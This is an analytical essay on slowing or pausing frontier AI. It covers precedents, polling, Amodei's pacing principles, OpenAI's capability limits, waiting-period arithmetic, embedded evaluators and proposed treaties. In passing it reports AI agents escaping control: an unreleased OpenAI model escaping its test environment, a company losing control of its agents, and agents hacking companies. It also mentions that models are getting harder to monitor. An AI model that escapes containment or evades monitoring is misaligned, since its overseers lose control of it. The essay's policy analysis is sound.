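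The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 worked much better. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and about nine have them today. Under the treaty, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for help with civil nuclear power. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

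Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium because it was scarce and difficult to make, as advanced chips are now. But a thief can copy an AI model's weights, which is impossible with uranium. The treaty also did little to restrain the countries that were ahead. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all American or Soviet. The countries leading in AI are the most likely to build superintelligence.

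| Technology | Cost of building it | Visibility | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned people | A well-equipped laboratory | Low until someone announces a birth | Small |
| Supersonic airliners | Billions of dollars | Total | Mostly losses |
| CFCs | Ordinary chemical plants | High, from air samples | Good, but substitutes also paid |
| Biological weapons | Low by military standards | Low | None |
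| Nuclear weapons | Billions of dollars and rare material | Fairly high | None from bombs, some from reactors |
| Superintelligence | Many billions of dollars at present | High for data centres, low for methods | Potentially enormous |

AI is easier to restrain than biological weapons because developing it is expensive and hard to hide, at least while training needs huge data centres. It is harder to restrain than any of the others because of the profits expected from it. None of the cases shows people giving up something they expected to be hugely profitable when they had no good substitute, so a ban would have no precedent among them. It would have the best chance if the people who expected to profit came to believe that the technology would kill them first.

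A country or company that can't stop the others may still improve the outcome. Grace built a simple model in which a careful developer faces a rival that spends everything on speed. In the model, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the careful developer's safety research helps the rival half as much as it helps its own project. With the figures she chose, the careful developer does best by putting everything into safety, even though it is then certain to lose the race, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning recklessly. The result depends on invented numbers and on the rival using the research, but it shows that being unable to stop rivals isn't enough to justify racing them, an inference the race models examined earlier.

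### Whether it is already too late

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, examines whether major governments could still restrict AI development enough if they came to see it as unacceptably risky. He assumes that they would forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research and check one another's compliance. He identifies 15 developments that would make this impossible.

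| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of hardware | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Limits on training ceasing to work | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous models coming into existence | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Politics turning against restraint | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The main hardware problem is losing track of chips already sold. Smuggled chips have no paper trail, some governments may refuse to reveal what they hold in military sites, and others may stockpile chips before a ban. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier. But even if that remained true, enough untracked chips could accumulate for a dangerous training run. Barnett rates the loss of track of chips as difficult to reverse, since governments would have to find them and persuade their owners to give them up.

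Limits on training could also fail because of algorithmic progress, the improvements in methods that let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. Governments would have to keep lowering their limit, and eventually someone might train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. Barnett calls algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make the world forget a method.

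He gives the same rating to developing a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the company never releases it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The company could promise to delete the model, but other countries could not verify that it had. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Barnett reckons that eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to this one, so it matters most.

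If people come to depend on AI at work, in the armed forces and in their private lives, and investors have put large sums into further progress, governments would find it costly and unpopular to restrain AI development. Barnett thinks they could reduce the cost by letting people keep using existing models, as long as none of them is catastrophically dangerous.

Whether it is already too late depends heavily on what counts as a dangerous model. If the term means a model that could directly cause a catastrophe, there is no good evidence that anyone has built one, and governments can still find most of the chips. But Barnett also includes models that could substantially help to develop such a system. AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, so by that definition some companies may already have built a dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor everyone who could run it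 as well as everyone who could train another, which Barnett says might be prohibitively difficult.

He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that governments may notice one only after passing it. So he wants them to act early with fairly cheap steps, such as finding out where the chips are. This is sensible, but his standard is demanding. He wants governments to be able to stop essentially every dangerous project, and says his measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much less assurance. A government that wanted to delay its rivals for three years could tolerate some cheating, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. Such a delay will probably still be possible after a watertight ban has become impossible.

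### Who gains from calling it inevitable

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach studied six US Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that industry witnesses often treated AI's advance as unstoppable and that senators adopted the idea. William Dally of Nvidia said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

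Leach also notes that the industry's witnesses contradicted themselves. They presented AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. If strict rules could stall AI, governments can slow it.

The evidence that senators got the idea from the industry is weaker. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third, so he did not get it from Dally. Blumenthal compared the rush into AI to a gold rush without law enforcement, which suggests he wanted laws. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, but Congress did not pass it. The hearings show that the industry's view of AI was common in the Senate, but not whether senators would have passed stricter laws without it.

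Company leaders have found it useful to write about advanced AI as inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by two of them, including one that Amodei wrote in 2024. Both present AGI as the next stage of human history, and Amodei wrote that AI would only bring humanity more quickly to where it was already going. A reader could easily forget that investors and engineers decided to build it. Amodei now calls for companies to slow down, so at least one of these leaders no longer makes the strong form of this claim.

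*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that people who don't build AI also tend to portray its course as fixed, including campaigners who warn of extinction, enthusiasts who reject regulation and some academic critics of the industry. Their conclusions range from support for centralised control to the belief that reform is futile. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the idea from the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil to Bostrom, who rejected their arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But people who already expect AGI are probably more likely to answer a survey about when it will arrive, as Bostrom and his co-author on one survey acknowledged.

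Developers benefit from talk of inevitability, but they did not invent it and are not the only ones to spread it. Knowing who benefits doesn't settle whether the other claims are true. Dafoe responds to the complaint that such talk takes away citizens' power to imagine something different. He argues that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what is possible, so that they can direct their efforts where they will have a lasting effect. This seems right, though the argument counts equally against exaggerating the obstacles.

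### Public opinion and the political shift of autumn 2026

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said this, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% too slow. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying too fast in May, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents gave the same answer to a similar question a few weeks later. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) put the figure at 64% by the autumn.

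These polls worded their questions differently, so small changes mean little. But they show no sign of a jump between February and the autumn, even though the Hugging Face break-in and the argument about extinction came in between. Most Americans had made up their minds before these events gave them better reasons for their views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that they want to slow development but not stop it.

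The politics changed in the autumn. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that AI safety researchers had joined forces with people on the left, many of whom had distrusted them as part of the same Silicon Valley circle as the companies. Anger over data centres was already growing when the Hugging Face incident showed that a company could lose control of its own agents. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson ended up on the same side. Sun thought the incident had achieved what years of talk about extinction had not. Her fellow guest Nathan Lambert was less impressed, and thought the story had spread because people like frightening stories.

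Shortly before the midterm elections, AI and data centres were important issues in the race for governor of Ohio and in Senate races in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's approach, according to *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain from it. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. About 8 in 10 say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China.

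Barnett's worry that the public will come to depend on AI and resist any limits has not come true so far. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 50% of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, but 57% thought it was bad for society. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. People can apparently use a technology every day and still want the government to limit it, as they do with cars.

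Public opinion makes restraint possible but not likely. A 2025 poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) found that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, but companies sped up. Sun doubts that anyone will rank AI among their top five issues when they vote, which would leave politicians free to agree with the public and do little. The polls also cover only Americans, and a lasting slowdown would need the agreement of China's leaders, who don't face competitive elections.

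## Slowing development without stopping it

Most Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop, and in the second half of 2026 the heads of several AI companies began asking for the same thing. They call it pacing, or slowing the growth of AI abilities so that safety work can keep up. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, adds that the extra time could also go into precautions outside the companies, such as better security around biology laboratories. Pacing appeals to people who think a ban is impossible and a race is reckless, but it is awkward to turn into law because a rule has to define how fast is too fast.

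### How a pacing rule works

Suppose a law covers any new model that beats all earlier ones at AI research by some margin. The developer must either wait 60 days before using the model to help build its successor or prove that its monitors reliably notice when the model cheats. Inspectors with access to the developer's systems check that the model isn't doing the forbidden work. A developer that breaks the rule pays a fine or loses permission to release the model.

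If the trigger is vague, companies will argue that it doesn't apply to them. If nobody inspects, each company will suspect its rivals of cheating, which is enough to keep everyone racing in an assurance game. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies write speed limits into their own safety policies and let a responsible outsider approve any decision to improve AI abilities rapidly. One benefit would be that each company could see that the others were behaving responsibly.

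The expected penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating. If skipping the wait earns a company $1 billion and inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. If the government also blocks the model when it catches a violation, the company loses the gain as well, and a fine of just over $1 billion is enough.

### The July statement

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Dario Amodei's, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), shows that 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. By early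 August the total was 1,324, and Willison (2026) noted that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence had signed.

The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This was less than some headlines implied, and they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball, one of the signers, said that most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. On that reading, pacing means holding back an acceleration that has not fully arrived, which would probably disappoint people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

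OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording, and Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios, so the statement was not purely a staff revolt. OpenAI's involvement doesn't make the signers insincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed because he agreed with the statement. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because they would be frightened if the signers meant it. The statement also won some support in Congress, where Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026).

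### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei set out a fuller plan in September. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its own staff, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to giving such access at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

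Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the plan within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI*). Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *I Love Technology but I Love People More*). In China, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because Amodei wanted to keep American limits on chip exports while negotiating.

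On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, which the conservative blog Hot Air summarises in some detail while attacking them in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the dangers of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before release. It discloses serious incidents to the public and shares sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
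2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or private testers they license, check models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control. The government can block a release, or even internal use, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company admits outside evaluators, who may be government employees or come from licensed private organisations.
4. A speed limit: companies wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The agency in charge can lengthen the wait.
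5. Pacing the frontier: a qualified agency decides which safeguards each level of ability requires, and blocks models that lack them.

The fifth principle goes furthest because it would let the agency block a model that posed no imminent danger if its abilities had outpaced its safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He suggests giving the job to the AI testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

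He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### OpenAI's limits on ability

OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman want the limits even if researchers solve alignment completely, since people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew.

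Amodei's waiting period would slow AI development without limiting how capable AI may become, whereas OpenAI's proposal would set a capability level that no company may pass until its safeguards are good enough. A waiting period ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything from it. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company might have to wait years at a threshold if the safety problem proved hard, so the limit could work like a pause.

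Pachocki had already asked developers, in an essay on 22 November, to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require, as A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, since models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

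OpenAI proposes measuring ability with perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. Suppose a text is two words long, and the model predicted the first word with a probability of 1/2 and the second with a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words.

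Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a single number that is hard to dispute. But companies would have to test on the same secret text, because a model that had seen the text in training would score too well. They would also need a common unit, since different models split text into different pieces. And a model can become more capable by reasoning longer at inference without getting better at predicting text, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well. OpenAI has started publishing its perplexity figures, although rivals could learn from them.

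Altman calls the limits a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The post does not specify a figure for the first threshold, who would carry out inspections, or what the penalties would be.

### What a waiting period would buy

The waiting period is the only proposal precise enough to test with arithmetic. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can go ahead during the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

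If a company takes 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last one, a 14-day wait before using each new model would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, a 60-day wait by 50% and a 90-day wait by 75%, assuming no useful research could happen during the wait. These are upper limits, because staff will keep working with the older model. If the new model makes research m times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days lengthens the cycle by only w × (1 − 1/m) days.

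| Wait | No research during the wait | New model makes research 3 times as fast | New model makes research 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% longer | 8% longer | 4% longer |
| 60 days | 50% longer | 33% longer | 17% longer |
| 90 days | 75% longer | 50% longer | 25% longer |

The rule slows companies most when each model is a big improvement on the last, as would happen in an intelligence explosion, and has little effect when progress is gradual. That seems sensible for a safety rule.

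A wait also limits how often improvements can compound. If each model must wait 60 days before helping to build the next, the chain can have at most about six links in a year, however capable the models are. The maximum is four with a 90-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. Inspectors who needed three months to study each model could keep up under the 90-day wait but would fall far behind under the 14-day one.

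Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because research continued on the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind the one being held back. The 126-day delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

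Other forecasting models would give different totals, and Amodei's fifth principle might cause a much longer delay. Still, a waiting period on its own looks like a guard against runaway acceleration but a poor way to gain time for research.

Companies could also get round it. A developer could make several small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly more capable", or describe work on abilities as work on safety. Some research is both, since teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful for building the next one.

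### What the companies have done

Anthropic has gone further than its competitors in slowing itself down, at least on paper. It delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and the company used it to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Parekh adds that over 100 more technical staff are moving to safety work. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

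Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay on 26 October, as one of the business risks in the documents for its stock market listing. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

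The newsletter's author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a listing document carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but Anthropic chose its length and decides when it ends. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, a gap that The Straits Times attributes to investors' pressure to keep up in the race.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also stopped its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and moved resources to safety. It says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That month Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue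 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company gives up less by pausing training when it needs the chips for its customers anyway.

Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay to the series was short.

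Google has not joined in. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although an employee had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Its example shows why both Amodei and Altman ask for common rules.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had much the same access to Anthropic's new models as its employees, according to *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, on the Italian site Punto Informatico. Anthropic said in October that it could not veto their reports but could insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and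 ask them to delay publication.

The first results were useful. METR needed this kind of access to measure how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which outsiders could not have worked out from the models on sale. But Anthropic's redactions showed the limits of the arrangement. Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice. In his response to Amodei's second essay, he explains that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and annoying.

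Hot Air doubts the evaluators' independence, because many of them come from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic's founders and depend on related funding. The concern is reasonable in principle, since few people outside that movement have the expertise. But in May METR publicly criticised Anthropic's case that its models were safe, which is evidence of independence. Amodei's proposal would also allow the inspectors to be government employees, who would have different loyalties.

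The US government has taken up one part of pacing, the use of inspectors. On 29 September President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's. In early December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have settled standards to audit against. Neither deadline obliges a company to slow down, but if the companies meet them, a later law that did require slowing down under set conditions would have people in place to enforce it.

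### Measuring the frontier

Each of these proposals needs a way to decide which models it covers, and there is no agreed method. Compute is the easiest thing to measure. California and New York have laws that apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A complaint reported in Hot Air is that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models take. A threshold that low could cover smaller companies far from the frontier, although Amodei says he wants to regulate only those at or close to it.

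A high compute threshold, though, becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At the slowest estimated rate of progress, threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take 10^26 in about two years. At the fastest, sixtyfold a year, it will take about seven months to reach that point. A fixed threshold therefore covers too many companies at first or misses dangerous models later.

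Tests of a model's abilities track the danger more closely, but they depend on knowing what to test. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because scientists cannot yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

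The waiting period is least affected by this problem. Mistakenly making a harmless model wait 60 days slows a company's research a little, but a regulator who mistakenly approves a dangerous model because it passed a test may not be able to correct the error. For now, it would be sensible to set a low threshold for requiring the waiting period and to be cautious about trusting test results that let a company proceed.

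### Antitrust law

American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and an agreement among AI companies to develop more slowly closely resembles that, whatever the motive. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks between companies, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

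Supporting the same idea in public is very different from secretly agreeing to limit production, but even a failed lawsuit can discourage companies from talking. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on whether AI companies should have an exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies could discuss.

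Much of Amodei's plan avoids the problem, because a company that delays its own training has made no agreement with anyone, and a company that waits 60 days because Congress ordered it to is obeying a law. The shared standards that OpenAI wants are more exposed to it, since competitors would decide together when each of them could build a better product. This is a good reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement, if legislation is possible.

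### State laws and the President's veto

Congress can override state laws, and AI companies have often wanted it to, so that they face one set of rules instead of fifty. California, New York and Illinois have led the states on frontier AI. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), legislators behind three of the strongest state measures treated reports of AI agents hacking companies as a warning.

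The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June proposal for a national framework built out of state laws, which the company called "reverse federalism". In September, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national requirements and would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

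Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than Amodei proposes. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, says the only federal bill the company has promoted was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger, which is almost the reverse of Amodei's fifth principle. A company can change its position in a month, but legislators have reason to judge the proposal by what Anthropic's lobbyists support next.

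Even a bill with Anthropic's full support would be hard to pass. Punto Informatico notes that the Democrats' new majority in Congress makes a law more likely but that Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a pacing law would need many Republican votes. Trump opposes a slowdown, and Parekh says that Washington dismissed Amodei's September plan as a hoax. Until Trump leaves office in January 2029, the states and the voluntary Accord are more likely ways to slow development.

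### Critics who think it is too weak

Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligence outright, reject pacing because it still leads to superintelligence. Sanders says that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes the narrower criticism that the waiting periods are too short to prevent progress from "dramatically accelerating". Gould and Bostock's figures support this.

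Mowshowitz mostly likes the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. A company could write a reassuring risk report in bad faith, and he accuses Anthropic of having already written one safety document to satisfy California's law while keeping another for actual use. The large companies already test their models before release, so a law requiring tests would change little unless somebody could act on a bad result. The second and fifth principles include powers to block models for this reason, but the October draft shows how easily lobbyists could remove them.

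Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He therefore considers an international agreement necessary, while Amodei seems to think that the United States could do most of the job alone. Amodei's plan may be enough if aligning superintelligence takes another year or two of work, but if it takes ten, the plan would delay the problem by a few months without solving it.

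### Critics who reject it

Since 2025, David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. In August 2026 he attacked an earlier proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for a body that would test models before release. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won. He also made the common criticism that such rules would entrench the biggest companies.

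Queues are a serious worry for the testing principle, because an understaffed agency could hold up every release. They don't affect the waiting period, which restricts what a company does with a model internally, so customers could have a new model on the day its developer finished training it.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticises Amodei for writing at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A government that can block any model can also block one that the government's critics find useful, or demand favours in exchange for approval. Publishing the regulator's decisions and letting companies appeal against them would limit such abuse, and Amodei does want the power to block models to follow a defined procedure.

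The objection Trump cares about is China. Amodei's law would bind only American companies, and Hot Air points out that a Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the best reply, estimating that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, published research and stolen secrets. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy, so they slow down too.

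ChinaTalk still expects limits on American companies' computing power or automated research to use up part of the lead, though probably not all of it. Gould and Bostock's delay of 126 days, about four months, would cut a lead of six to seven months to two or three even if China did not slow at all. That would be uncomfortable but not a defeat, and the estimate leaves out the fact that China would have less to copy. The argument is much weaker for a slowdown lasting several years.

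### The companies' interests

A slowdown helps a leading company if it holds back everyone behind it, and a lagging company if it holds back the leaders. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 listing price in the week before the second essay, but were up about 8% at $98.85 on the morning it appeared. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

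People doubted Anthropic's sincerity before it had a share price. In June it suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). According to Tech Trenches, the company's pledge at that time applied only if every rival did the same. The steps it took in the autumn had no such condition, which is some evidence of good faith, although Anthropic can drop them whenever it likes.

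Bullock has proposed that someone write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes, and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

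## Pausing or banning the most powerful AI

Even the strong federal law that Bullock wants would let companies keep building more capable models, as long as each met the safety rules. A pause would stop that work for a time, while a ban would stop it permanently or until someone lifted it. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month halt, and campaigners have since moved towards conditional bans, as EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* describes. Four proposals made since October 2025 differ considerably in their details.

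| Proposal | What it forbids | Who enforces it | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | No fixed term | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the public strongly supports it |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Possibly decades | The coalition decides that superintelligence can go ahead safely |
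| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence for good, and other advanced AI development for now | A new federal department | The ban is permanent and the pause is temporary | The pause ends when the department has its rules ready |
| Hardwired pause, October 2026 | Making chips that can train frontier models | Governments that control the chip supply chain | About ten years | Governments let factories make those chips again |

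### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Work on other kinds of AI could continue. The 134,000 or so signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry, as well as political opponents such as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

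The statement gives no way to tell when either condition holds. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5%. Few people would call an aircraft safe at those odds, so scientific agreement looks a long way off. Public support does too, at least in America. In the autumn poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slow, as josefely (2026) points out in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*

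This vagueness is acceptable in a petition, which needs as many signatures as possible. A law would have to specify who decides, and account for the possibility that scientists agree but are wrong, or that a company uses a very persuasive AI to win public support.

### A treaty that limits training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the signers' demand into a draft treaty. All four authors, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

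The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do anything smaller freely. The ceiling is about a thousandth of what today's frontier models take. Two open-weight models from 2025 would have exceeded it, DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model. They also expect better algorithms to make models trained at the limit more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any treaty takes effect. People could keep using existing AI systems.

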